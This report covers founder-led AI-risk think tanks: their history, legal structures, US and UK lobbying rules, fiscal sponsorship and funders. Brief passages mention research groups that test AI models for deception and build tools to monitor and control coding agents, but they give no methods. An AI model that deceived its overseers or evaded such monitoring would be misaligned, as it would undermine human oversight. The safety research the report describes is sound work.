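# Founder-led think tanks on AI risk: setting them up, choosing a strategy and changing course

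## What these organisations are and how they came about

Founder-led think tanks on AI risk are small research and policy institutes whose staff try to lower the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) ends in disaster. Most work in the United States or Britain. They publish papers, brief officials, draft laws, hold conferences and train newcomers. Many started with one or two people and enough money for a few years. The oldest, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), dates from 2000. By the mid-2020s there were dozens. In a survey commissioned by the research group Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens counted 77 organisations working on AI policy, advocacy about AI risk or AI's effects on animals.

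In this report, a think tank is an institute that produces ideas for public decisions. It is founder-led if its founders still set its direction or did so for most of its life. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, is a clear case. Its *Our people* page lists all five founders on the board, one as chair and another as president and chief executive. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a borderline case. Allan Dafoe founded it at Oxford in 2018 and took a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, three years later. Ben Garfinkel, an early Oxford colleague, now leads it.

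### Between the university, politics, business and the media

More than three decades of academic research have produced no agreed definition of a think tank, according to the sociologist Thomas Medvetz in *The Double Opacity of Think Tanks*. He proposes looking at where think tanks stand in relation to other institutions instead of searching for an essence. In *Think Tanks and the Rise of Savvy Policy Entrepreneurs*, he places them in the gaps between government agencies, parties, universities and lobbying firms. The chapter *Murky Power* (2012) gives his term for such a body, "boundary organization", which means one that is distinctive and effective because of its position in between.

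Think tanks build that position by borrowing some things from each neighbouring field and refusing others, according to On Think Tanks' *Book Review* (2014) of Medvetz's book. They claim academic qualifications but reject the academic way of working, and they want to be topical like the media without being shallow. This gives them power in a policy process where legitimacy normally comes from votes.

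Medvetz found that think-tank experts tend to produce simplified and sometimes pseudo-scientific work because they have to persuade politicians, journalists and funders at once. He recalls that after the attacks of September 2001, many experts dropped their topics and proposed "terrorism studies". In an interview with Bruckner (2015), in *The Think Tank Scholar*, he also argued that the terms of a debate are mostly set before a think tank joins it, so even a well-funded one tends to confirm them. He granted that think tanks are useful for summarising complicated matters and putting new issues on the political agenda.

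Some of his evidence, which comes from Washington and general policy think tanks, fits the AI-risk institutes well. For example, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University, wrote partly on less relevant topics in its early years to pay the bills, according to Anders Sandberg's history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). The charge of staying inside the accepted debate fits the institutes much less well.

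Sandberg, who worked at FHI almost from the start, describes a search for problems that nobody yet recognised, and recalls that people sneered at it. Medvetz's account applies again to funding. Sandberg writes that a large donor which shared FHI's mission left its researchers free to follow their own judgement. Medvetz would probably answer that a shared outlook is also a constraint, and that insiders find it hard to notice.

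### The working vocabulary

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes deaths or loss of human control on a very large scale, up to extinction. Much of the worry is about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Concern extends well beyond the think tanks. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, wrote a one-sentence statement that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Over 700 researchers and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have signed it, according to CAIS's page *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*. Their signatures show that the worry is respectable but are not a measure of the risk.

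Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term doesn't specify how capable the system must be. Dickens distinguishes it from human-level AI, which could match the economic output of at least half of humanity, and from superintelligence, which would vastly outperform people at every task. AI might become transformative at either level or somewhere between them.

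Timelines are estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. When the founders of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, launched it, they gave an estimate for a related milestone. They thought AI would most likely do the bulk of AI research within two to eight years. Timelines affect which strategy people choose. Dickens thinks it would be ideal to spend 10 to 20 years on research, until experts agree on how to govern AI, and only then campaign, but he expects transformative AI to come too soon for that. Someone who shared his fears but expected it later could still choose to do the research first.

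A theory of change sets out the steps by which an organisation's work is meant to lead to its goal, and the assumptions behind each step. The launch post of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group, contains a fairly complete one. CAIP's staff would write legislative text and urge Congress to pass it. Congress would create a federal authority to license advanced AI systems and monitor the hardware they run on. In a clear emergency, that authority would shut down development. The plan depends on Congress acting, on the authority recognising an emergency, and on a shutdown in one country being enough. Writing out the steps lets critics identify which ones look weak.

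The think tanks' work falls under three strategies: research, advocacy and coordination. Research produces findings or proposals for others to use, as when an engineer measures the traffic outside a school and reports which speed limit would prevent most injuries. Advocacy means persuading lawmakers, officials or the public to take a particular course. A parent who urges the council to adopt that speed limit is an advocate. Coordination means bringing other actors to meet, agree, divide work or speak together. For example, a head teacher might bring the police and the bus company together to settle who will do what.

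Few institutes keep to one strategy. The Center for AI Safety's *About us* page lists research, advocacy and field-building (the funding, teaching and equipment that turn a new topic into a recognised field). GovAI's staff do research for governments and companies and also run fellowships. An organisation's main strategy is therefore the one that takes most of its effort.

### Three waves

The first wave, from 2000 to 2012, consisted of a few institutes whose people knew one another. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an entry on the EA Forum, where the effective altruism movement discusses how to do the most good with limited resources. The founders first planned to build a benevolent superhuman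 AI themselves, and MIRI has changed its strategy several times since. It began accepting donations in April 2001, after obtaining tax-exempt status, according to the Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 with a grant from the Oxford benefactor James Martin that paid for a few people for three years. Bostrom told the magazine Asterisk that he wanted "brainpower especially", along with a willingness to work where no clear method existed yet. In its first years FHI worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, not AI, and had only three salaried researchers besides its director. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential). The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014.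 FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped start a sister institute at Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, in 2012.

Funding distinguishes the second wave of organisations, which began in about 2014. Five founders launched FLI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2014. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists them as Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Krakovna coordinated the volunteers who ran it at first, according to FLI's *About us* page. In January 2015, FLI brought AI developers together with economists, lawyers and ethicists in Puerto Rico, and that year it opened a grant programme for AI safety, according to its *Our history* page. FHI researchers won $1.8 million in the first round.

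Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, gave larger sums. By Sandberg's account, FHI received £1.6 million from it in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about ten times what Martin's school had provided in FHI's first six years, although much of the grant stayed unspent. FHI grew to around 40 staff. MIRI had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022. Dafoe built up GovAI inside FHI during these years, and Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang started CAIS in 2022.

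The third wave followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Politicians and newspapers wanted to hear about AI, and in March 2023 FLI published an open letter calling for a pause on training systems larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Many of the new groups addressed lawmakers or the public directly. CAIP's founders contrasted it with organisations that develop ideas and build influence for later use. They wanted to get laws passed at once and to speak openly about extinction. CAIP ran out of money in 2025. Researchers also founded new institutes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, set up the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. Forethought's four founders took up questions about the transition to superintelligence that they considered too strange for ordinary policy debate.

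| Organisation | Founders | Year | Country | First legal home | Main strategy | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins | 2000 | US | Own nonprofit | Research for most of its life; advocacy since 2023 | Active |
| FHI | Nick Bostrom | 2005 | UK | Oxford University | Research | Closed in April 2024 |
| FLI | Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark | 2014 | US | Own nonprofit | Advocacy, with grantmaking and coordination | Active, with over 20 full-time staff |
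| GovAI | Allan Dafoe | 2018 | UK | Oxford University, within FHI | Research | Active; independent since 2021 |
| CAIS | Dan Hendrycks, Oliver Zhang | 2022 | US | Own nonprofit | Research and field-building | Active; new papers in September 2026 |
| CAIP | Thomas Larsen, first chief executive | 2023 | US | Own nonprofit | Advocacy | Closed in 2025 |
| AI Futures Project | Daniel Kokotajlo | 2024 | US | Own nonprofit | Research | Published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025 |
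| Forethought | Max Dalton, Will MacAskill, Tom Davidson, Amrit Sidhu-Brar | 2025 (launch) | UK | Nonprofit | Research | Active |

### The life of an institute, and who tells it

An institute's life has six stages: founding, funding, choosing a strategy, growth, revision and ending. FHI went through all of them in 19 years, though not in that order. It turned from human enhancement to AI around 2011, well before it received the grants that made it large. It closed after a long conflict with the university faculty that housed it. MIRI is older, has revised its strategy repeatedly and still operates.

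Insiders wrote most of the evidence about these stages, which limits what readers can learn from it. Sandberg warns that his history of FHI is neither unbiased nor complete. Dickens assumes that misaligned AI could cause extinction, and says that he has no background in policy and spent three months on his survey. Funders are close to the field too. The Open Philanthropy write-up of a grant to MIRI gives the judgement of three people, one of whom, Daniel Dewey, had earlier worked on AI safety at FHI. Medvetz is an outsider, but he studied think tanks in general, before most of these organisations existed.

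Insiders also give different reasons for GovAI's departure from Oxford in 2021. Sandberg writes that it left to escape the faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. In their announcement at the time, GovAI's staff said the immediate cause was that Dafoe had the chance of a job at DeepMind, the university would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his position there. They added that they had already been considering independence, partly for the lighter administration. The two accounts are compatible, but a founder who read only Sandberg's would blame bureaucracy and miss how much depended on one person's appointment.

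## Choosing a legal home

An institute's legal home determines who employs its staff, who holds its money and who can close it. Founders have to pick one before they know how large the institute will become, and moving later is slow.

Think tanks in this field commonly choose one of five legal homes. A university institute is a unit inside a faculty or department. A 501(c)(3) charity, named after a section of the US tax code, is a tax-exempt body that can receive tax-deductible gifts and may lobby only within limits. A 501(c)(4) organisation is also tax-exempt and may lobby without a spending limit, but its donors cannot claim a charitable deduction. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that legally houses a new project and handles its money and staff. The fifth option is a company, in this field often a public benefit corporation (PBC), which is a for-profit company with a stated public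 mission.

| Home | Control of hiring, money and publication | Lobbying | Speed of starting | What makes leaving hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University institute | University appoints staff and receives grants; researchers choose their topics | Within the university's own rules | Depends on a donor and a host faculty | Contracts, unspent grants and the university's name stay behind |
| 501(c)(3) charity | Its own board | Limited | About six months for most full applications | Assets have to stay in charitable use |
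| 501(c)(4) organisation | Its own board | No spending limit | Can start after notifying the tax authority | Becoming a charity means a new application and less lobbying |
| Project under a fiscal sponsor | Founders run it; the sponsor employs staff and holds money | Shares the sponsor's limit | Fast, if a sponsor accepts it | Staff, visas, contracts and intellectual property all have to move |
| Company | Directors, whom shareholders normally elect | No charity limit | Fast to register, but it needs investors or customers | Investors own part of it |

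### A university institute: FHI at Oxford

Nick Bostrom was already a member of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy when James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave the university more than £70 million. A small part of that gift paid for FHI's first three years. Martin's school at Oxford then repeatedly extended its support and, by Sandberg's figures, supplied 60% of FHI's money up to 2016. The reinsurance company Amlin and private donors supplied 20% each. Oxford also gave FHI some protection. In a 2018 poem, Bostrom wrote that the university's inefficiency left hiding places where fragile things could grow.

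The university controlled appointments. Faculty members from outside FHI sat on the hiring panels, so candidates had to make sense to philosophers. FHI found it nearly impossible to hire senior people whose main field wasn't philosophy, and all new staff had to fit Oxford's pay structure. Sandberg writes that firing people was "basically impossible", so FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30% of them. The short contracts let Bostrom take a chance on unusual people, but they also meant the faculty could later end the institute by not renewing them.

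Bostrom kept control of what FHI studied. By 2010 its researchers had concluded that human enhancement mattered less than catastrophic risks and AI. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI, where an early manuscript of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* circulated. It hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical AI safety in 2011 and 2012. Martin's school helped fund this shift with a second large grant, for research on long-range technological change. Few conventional funders would have allowed a philosophy institute to move so far from its first topic.

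The arrangement came under strain as FHI grew. According to Asterisk, the institute became larger than the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Niel Bowerman, its assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told the magazine that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world." Administration was also slow. Staff used "one Oxford" to mean the amount of work involved in 308 emails, the number they once counted to get a small grant paid into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

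In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. It sometimes relaxed the hiring freeze after negotiation, but FHI could not replace the researchers who left. Jan Kulveit, who had led a forecasting project during the first wave of COVID-19, wanted to extend it worldwide and had an offer of philanthropic money. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers. FHI then asked its largest donor, Open Philanthropy, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Staff told Asterisk that Oxford reacted badly to this.

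Relations inside FHI were also poor by then. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt did not send it to them. Bostrom thought it was well-meaning but said it set FHI back administratively by about a year. In 2022 FHI lost the ability to update its own website, and by June of that year its headcount had fallen to its 2017 level.

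In January 2023 Bostrom published a 1996 email in which he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people, along with an apology. The university suspended him while it investigated and barred him from contacting his colleagues. Staff who asked about FHI's future learned that the university would discuss it only with its director, Bostrom. In August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere, and he returned to work.

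Senior staff had meanwhile looked for a solution. They discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty, leaving the university altogether, and having a chief executive manage FHI while Bostrom directed research. None of these plans succeeded, partly because staff valued the Oxford name. In late 2023 the philosophy faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024.

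Sandberg blames the closure on "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but he also lists what FHI did wrong. It put too little effort into university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty. It misjudged several times how other parts of the university would receive its messages. It also kept the informal structure of a small group after growing too large for it.

Outside reporting supports the self-criticism. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's former administrator, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative." Asterisk describes small irritations that accumulated: staff used Gmail instead of Outlook, travelled without risk assessments and forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card, which left the faculty with the bill.

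In its statement, Oxford said only that it regularly considers the best structures for academic research, that it had decided to close FHI after doing so, and that it recognised the institute's contribution. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute and that the email had played no part in the decision. Oxford has not contradicted him. Chris Timpson, who became the faculty's chair in 2018, declined to comment.

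The evidence that FHI neglected its host is strong because it comes from people who admired the institute and had worked there. There is weaker evidence that the faculty set out to stifle the institute. Every former staff member Asterisk interviewed believed this, but they saw only one side of the dispute, and the magazine receives money from Open Philanthropy. According to Asterisk, the Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional research group, had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy. That is a single comparison, but it suggests that Oxford could house a young institute whose work looked like academic philosophy. Bureaucracy and neglect probably made each other worse, because a founder who dislikes administration avoids the people who could make it easier.

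### A US charity and its lobbying limit

A separate charity is independent of a university faculty, and its own board controls hiring, spending and publication. But the founder has to build an administration from nothing and may wait months for tax-exempt status. In early 2026 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issued 80% of its decisions on the full application within 191 days, and 80% of those on the short form, which only some applicants may use, within 22 days. The IRS's *Applying for exemption* lists reasons for moving a case up the queue, including a pending grant that a group needs to keep operating.

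A think tank that depends on a single donor may be classed as a private foundation, which faces stricter rules on political activity than a public charity. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), written for the US Congress, explains that 501(c)(3) public charities draw on a variety of funding sources, while private foundations draw on few. The law presumes that a new 501(c)(3) body is a private foundation unless it shows otherwise, usually by proving public support. A think tank with one donor therefore needs legal advice on its status before it plans any lobbying.

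All 501(c)(3) organizations must stay out of election campaigns. Public charities may lobby, which means contacting legislators about legislation, urging the public to contact them, or advocating for or against a law. Much of a research institute's work falls outside this definition, including Chung's examples of nonpartisan analysis, testimony that a legislature has officially requested, and contact with government agencies about matters other than legislation. A paper that compares ways of licensing AI developers would normally count as research. An email asking a senator to vote for a licensing bill is direct lobbying, and an advertisement asking readers to phone the senator about it is grassroots lobbying. The boundary is not always clear, since an appeal to the public can count as lobbying even if it mentions no specific bill.

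By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, but the rule sets no numerical limit. Public charities other than churches can choose the expenditure test instead, which sets a limit in dollars. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* and a 2026 paper from Political Law Briefing both give the limit as 20% of the first $500,000 of spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. The Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Nonprofit Lobbying and the 501(h) Election* defines this spending as all payments in a year except those for investment management, unrelated businesses and certain fundraising costs.

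For a charity that spends $8 million, the sum is:

- 20% of the first $500,000 = $100,000
- 15% of the next $500,000 = $75,000
- 10% of the next $500,000 = $50,000
- 5% of the remaining $6.5 million = $325,000
- Total = $550,000

A charity may spend at most a quarter of the $550,000 total, or $137,500, on grassroots lobbying. If it spent that much on appeals to the public, it would have $412,500 left for direct lobbying.

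| Annual spending | Lobbying limit | Share of spending | Of which grassroots |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% | $25,000 |
| $2 million | $250,000 | 12.5% | $62,500 |
| $8 million | $550,000 | 6.9% | $137,500 |
| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9% | $250,000 |
| $40 million | $1 million | 2.5% | $250,000 |

A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess. If the $8 million charity spent $650,000 on direct lobbying, it would owe $25,000. It would lose its exemption only if it normally spent more than 150% of the limit, or $825,000 in this case. The IRS judges this over four years. The grassroots limit works the same way.

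A charity can choose the test by filing a one-page form, yet Chung cites a 2012 estimate that fewer than 2% of eligible charities had done so. A small institute that plans to lobby has good reason to choose it, because the limit is generous at that size and a known number is easier to manage than the word "substantial". The $1 million cap makes the test less attractive to very large charities, which might reasonably prefer the vaguer rule.

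### A 501(c)(4), alone or beside a charity

Groups that exist mainly to change the law need more freedom to lobby than a charity has. A 501(c)(4) organisation can spend its whole budget on lobbying, and it may also take part in election campaigns as long as campaigning is not its primary activity. The Center for AI Policy chose this form. Like a charity, a 501(c)(4) has its own board, which controls its hiring, money and publications.

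It can also start sooner. A new group notifies the IRS electronically, and formal recognition is optional, according to *How Long Does It Take to Get 501(c)(3) Status?* by the incorporation service Inc Authority. Groups that apply for recognition wait longer than charities. In early 2026, the IRS was issuing 80% of decisions on their applications within 229 days.

The disadvantage of a 501(c)(4) is that donors cannot deduct their gifts. A donor who would save 30 cents in tax on each dollar given to a charity saves nothing by giving to a 501(c)(4). Some groups therefore run both. The charity takes deductible gifts and pays for research, teaching and a limited amount of lobbying, while the 501(c)(4) raises separate money for work on bills and campaigns. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, has raised funds for both kinds of work, and the Center for AI Safety has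 a separate Action Fund.

The two bodies have to keep their money separate. Chung notes that the IRS may treat a charity as lobbying if it gives money to an organisation that lobbies, or lends to it on favourable terms. Free office space or staff time from the charity could raise the same problem, so two bodies that share staff need timesheets and separate accounts, which is a burden for a group of four or five. A single charity using the expenditure test will often be enough until its lobbying budget approaches the test's limit.

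Running a pair also affects how outsiders read the research. Legislators who receive a report from the charity and a request for their vote from its sister organisation may treat both as advocacy, even if the two organisations are legally separate and keep separate accounts.

### Campaigning rules for UK charities

British charity law regulates campaigning by its purpose more than by its amount. In England and Wales, the Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities (CC9)* lets charities campaign to achieve their purposes, but they cannot have a political purpose or do political work that is irrelevant to their charitable purposes. Trustees must weigh a campaign's possible benefits before approving it. In February, the Charity Commission (2026) reaffirmed its support for the right to campaign, provided charities remain independent of party politics.

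An institute founded to educate the public about AI could argue that a campaign for safety testing serves that purpose. But one founded only to get a bill through Parliament would probably have a political purpose, so it could not be a charity.

Under the Commission's rules, trustees must not let a charity become a vehicle for the personal or party political views of any trustee or staff member. This matters especially to founder-led institutes, because many founders in this field are well known for their opinions and speak for their institutes in public. A British founder who sits on the board should be able to show that the other trustees considered a campaign on its merits.

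Scotland has its own charity regulator, OSCR. Its guidance, *Charities and campaigning on political issues*, adds that a charity campaigning with non-charities must make sure that its partners' links to parties, politicians or candidates do not compromise its independence. This affects any charity in Scotland that joins a broad AI coalition, where some members are likely to be companies or political groups.

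### A project under a fiscal sponsor

Founders can start work before setting up their own legal entity by joining an existing one. Rethink Priorities, the research group that commissioned Dickens's survey, runs one of the main programmes in this field. It receives tax-exempt grants on a project's behalf, employs the staff through its American or British entities, runs payroll, handles tax and legal compliance, and helps with visas. Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* gives a typical starting fee of 14%. If the fee applied to the whole budget, a project with $1 million a year would pay $140,000 a year.

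The programme has few places. By the end of 2025 it had received 195 expressions of interest and supported 15 projects, which had spent $19.7 million between them.

How much control the founders keep depends on where the project came from. Rethink Priorities' *Announcing Special Projects* distinguishes projects that outsiders bring from those the organisation incubates itself. Outside founders keep the authority to make their own decisions, according to the organisation's *Seeking expressions of interest*. They choose whom to hire and what to publish. But their staff have contracts with the sponsor, and the sponsor's board is legally responsible for the money. Any lobbying they do counts towards the sponsor's limit, because the project has no separate tax status.

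In 2023, Rethink Priorities was sponsoring an outside project, Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour. Apollo's chief operating officer, Chris Akin, said that sponsorship let it launch "far more quickly than we could have on our own." Apollo left in January 2026 to become a company.

Truthful AI, which studies deception and misalignment in language models, moved to Rethink Priorities from another sponsor. Its director, Owain Evans, previously worked at FHI. In Davis and colleagues' 2025 review for Rethink Priorities, Evans says the support let the group hire quickly, pay competitive salaries and keep his visa. When the legal employer changes, a foreign director may lose the right to work unless the new employer can take over the visa in time. Both testimonials come from the sponsor's publicity, which is unlikely to feature unhappy projects.

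The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) differs because Rethink Priorities created it. Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* says its mission is to reduce risks from developing and deploying the most advanced AI systems. IAPS has its own funding rules and accepts no money from for-profit organisations. But its *Governance* also says that IAPS answers to Rethink Priorities' board and relies on its operations department.

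Rethink Priorities planned to spin IAPS off as a separate body in 2026. Davis and colleagues write that the preparations, along with changing US compliance requirements, made extra work for their operations staff. The IAPS website still described IAPS as a sponsored project after O'Brien's *After Mythos* (2026) appeared there in May. Even when both sides want the separation, someone has to set up new payroll, benefits, contracts and insurance while the research continues.

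Sponsorship suits a team that has a grant offer and a plan but no administrator. It works less well for a group that wants to lobby heavily or is likely to publish things that would embarrass its sponsor. Before signing, founders should find out who would own the research, the name and the unspent grants if they left the sponsor.

### A company

Apollo Research (2026) said it became a company because demand for its safety research and model testing was growing quickly and a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. It raised money from investors to build products that monitor AI agents, starting with tools for observing and controlling coding agents. Donors still support its governance work and part of its research.

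A company can also raise money faster than a charity. Luthien, a small AI safety group, decided to become a for-profit company because grants came too slowly to keep up with the market it wanted to influence. It had joined a start-up programme that accepted only for-profit companies, and it was still waiting for the IRS to decide on its tax-deductible status. Companies have no charitable exemption to lose, so the limits on charities' lobbying do not apply to them, although other lobbying and election laws do.

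A research group that becomes a company takes on investors as owners, and they expect a return. If it sells safety tools to AI developers, it also has a reason to avoid offending them. IAPS bans money from for-profit organisations to prevent that kind of pressure. Such a company can still do excellent technical work, but readers will have more reason to question its advice on how strictly to regulate its customers.

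Apollo has tried to limit the problem. It reserves the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows that far, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders. These directors may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, the founder of the AI Futures Project. The board had three seats at the time of the announcement, so the other two directors could outvote him in an ordinary vote. Apollo says it is working on further safeguards.

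Turning charitable work into a business also requires care, because donors gave their money for charitable ends. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to take, then paid the nonprofit that price. It plans to spend the remaining charitable funds on the original mission, for example on building the field of AI evaluation. Apollo had told its philanthropic funders from the beginning that it might become a company, which probably made the change easier to defend.

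The process can take far longer when more money is at stake. *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* reports that OpenAI's restructuring took 18 months of negotiation involving two state attorneys general. OpenAI's nonprofit kept oversight of the business and received a stake worth roughly $130 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025). No think tank will face a negotiation on that scale, but founders of a small one also cannot simply move a charity's assets into a company they own.

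### Signs that a home no longer fits

Most of these signs appeared at FHI years before it closed. Others come from the lobbying rules and from groups that outgrew a sponsor.

- Grant money sits unspent because the host cannot hire fast enough, as happened with much of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant to FHI.
- The host turns down money for work that is central to the mission.
- Getting a small approved grant paid takes weeks of staff time.
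- The institute outgrows its host, or most of its staff work in fields that the host does not recognise.
- The founder stops meeting the people who approve contracts, or asks a donor to go over their heads.
- The institute loses control of something basic, such as its own website.
- Researchers avoid mentioning a bill because the charity is close to its lobbying limit.
- The best available funding is of a kind that the legal form cannot accept, such as investment in a sponsored nonprofit project.

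A single sign may only call for a conversation with the host, but several at once are a reason to prepare an exit while the institute still has staff, money and a host willing to negotiate. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, managed this with its advanced AI programme. According to CFG's *Advanced AI programme finds a new home*, the board decided to move the work into Arq, a new foundation that will be financially and operationally independent, because the field was changing so fast that the work needed its own institution. Bostrom, by contrast, told Asterisk that he wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020, before it lost most of its researchers to the freeze.

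## Raising money and keeping reserves

A handful of wealthy people fund most think tanks working on AI risk, either directly or through grantmakers they finance. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for grant seekers, lists eleven funders, the largest of which are below.

| Funder | What it is | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 | $400 million | $1 billion |
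| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with some funds of its own | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests in companies | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Organiser of grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
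| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |

By these estimates, Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three-quarters of the money from all eleven funders in 2025 and will supply about 56% in 2026. Many of the numbers are guesses based on public information, and some money is counted twice because funders also give through one another.

### How each funder decides

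Coefficient Giving mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), by a member of its staff, describes how it finds AI projects. Some grants begin as proposals, which the grantmaker often reshapes. Others renew earlier grants, and the staff prefer to expand the best performers. Increasingly, the staff identify something the field lacks, recruit a founder to supply it and help that person start. They moved towards this third method as they came to expect advanced AI sooner, and closed one call for proposals to make time for it.

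Good groups can still be short of money. A commenter who has sometimes evaluated grants for SFF named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient Giving hadn't funded them. A staff member replied that a group may want other donors, may fall below the funder's bar for extra money, or may be waiting for a review that nobody has had time to do. A founder therefore learns little about the quality of the work from getting no answer or a smaller grant than hoped.

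Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of FLI, provides the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and a changing group of evaluators called recommenders advises him on where it should go. An applicant first needs a "speculation grant", a smaller early payment that one of Tallinn's trusted contacts can approve. Most of these grants arrive within a month of approval. The full round takes six to eight months, according to SFF.

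In that round, each recommender estimates how much good the next dollar would do for each applicant at every level of funding. For example, a recommender might place a high value on an institute's first $200,000, because it would keep the lead researcher, but very little on the next $500,000. Tallinn similarly estimates how far to trust each recommender. Software combines the two sets of estimates and simulates ways of dividing the money. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their estimates, and Tallinn makes the final adjustments.

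An applicant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does not need support from a majority of its recommenders. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommendations from twelve people on three panels. MIRI received $1.607 million, all but $46,000 of it from the three-person panel on freedom, which looks for ways to prevent AI from concentrating power. GovAI received almost nothing from that panel but $318,000 from the one on fairness. An institute whose work divides opinion probably has a better chance with SFF than with a committee that has to agree.

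MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and its president, Nate Soares, were recommenders in that round. This is a conflict of interest, but they sat on the main panel, which supplied the $46,000.

Most of MIRI's award was a matching pledge, which SFF pays only if other donors give too. SFF uses these pledges to bring in new donors and make its grantees less dependent on Tallinn. Applicants who accepted a matching pledge also got a boost in the software's calculation.

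Single large donors can move faster than either grantmaker and don't need to publish a method. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million soon after its founding. In January 2026 an anonymous donor approached MIRI and offered $2.9 million, and Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million shortly afterwards. Such money can also be lost. Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund promised grants to many groups in the effective altruism movement before his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. Some groups never received money they had counted on, and others faced demands to return money.

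Many small donors are less likely than a few large ones to stop giving at the same time, but they take more work to reach. MIRI ran a public fundraiser in December 2025, its first in six years. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) reports that it raised $1.8 million from about 350 people, an average of roughly $5,150. More than half were new donors, though returning donors gave 62% of the money. About 71% of the total arrived on or after Christmas Day, including $582,427 on 31 December. A leader relying on such a campaign would have to set next year's budget before knowing how much it had raised.

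### How the terms of a grant shape the work

A restricted grant pays only for an agreed purpose, while general support can pay for anything in the organisation's mission. Funders can have good reasons to restrict a grant. For example, a donor may trust an institute's forecasting team but not its plans for a conference. But when an institute accepts several restricted grants to cover its rent and salaries, its programme becomes a collection of projects that funders wanted, much as FHI took on less relevant topics in its early years.

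When Coefficient Giving recruits founders, it has chosen the problem before the institute exists. This can work well if the funder has seen a real gap. But a founder who later decides it was the wrong problem will have to persuade the funder that chose it.

Short grants favour work that yields something to show before the next application. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks past grantees to apply again for each grant, and different recommenders may judge each application. An institute with one year's money can write a policy brief on a bill before Congress, but it will struggle to hire someone for a three-year study of how to verify a treaty.

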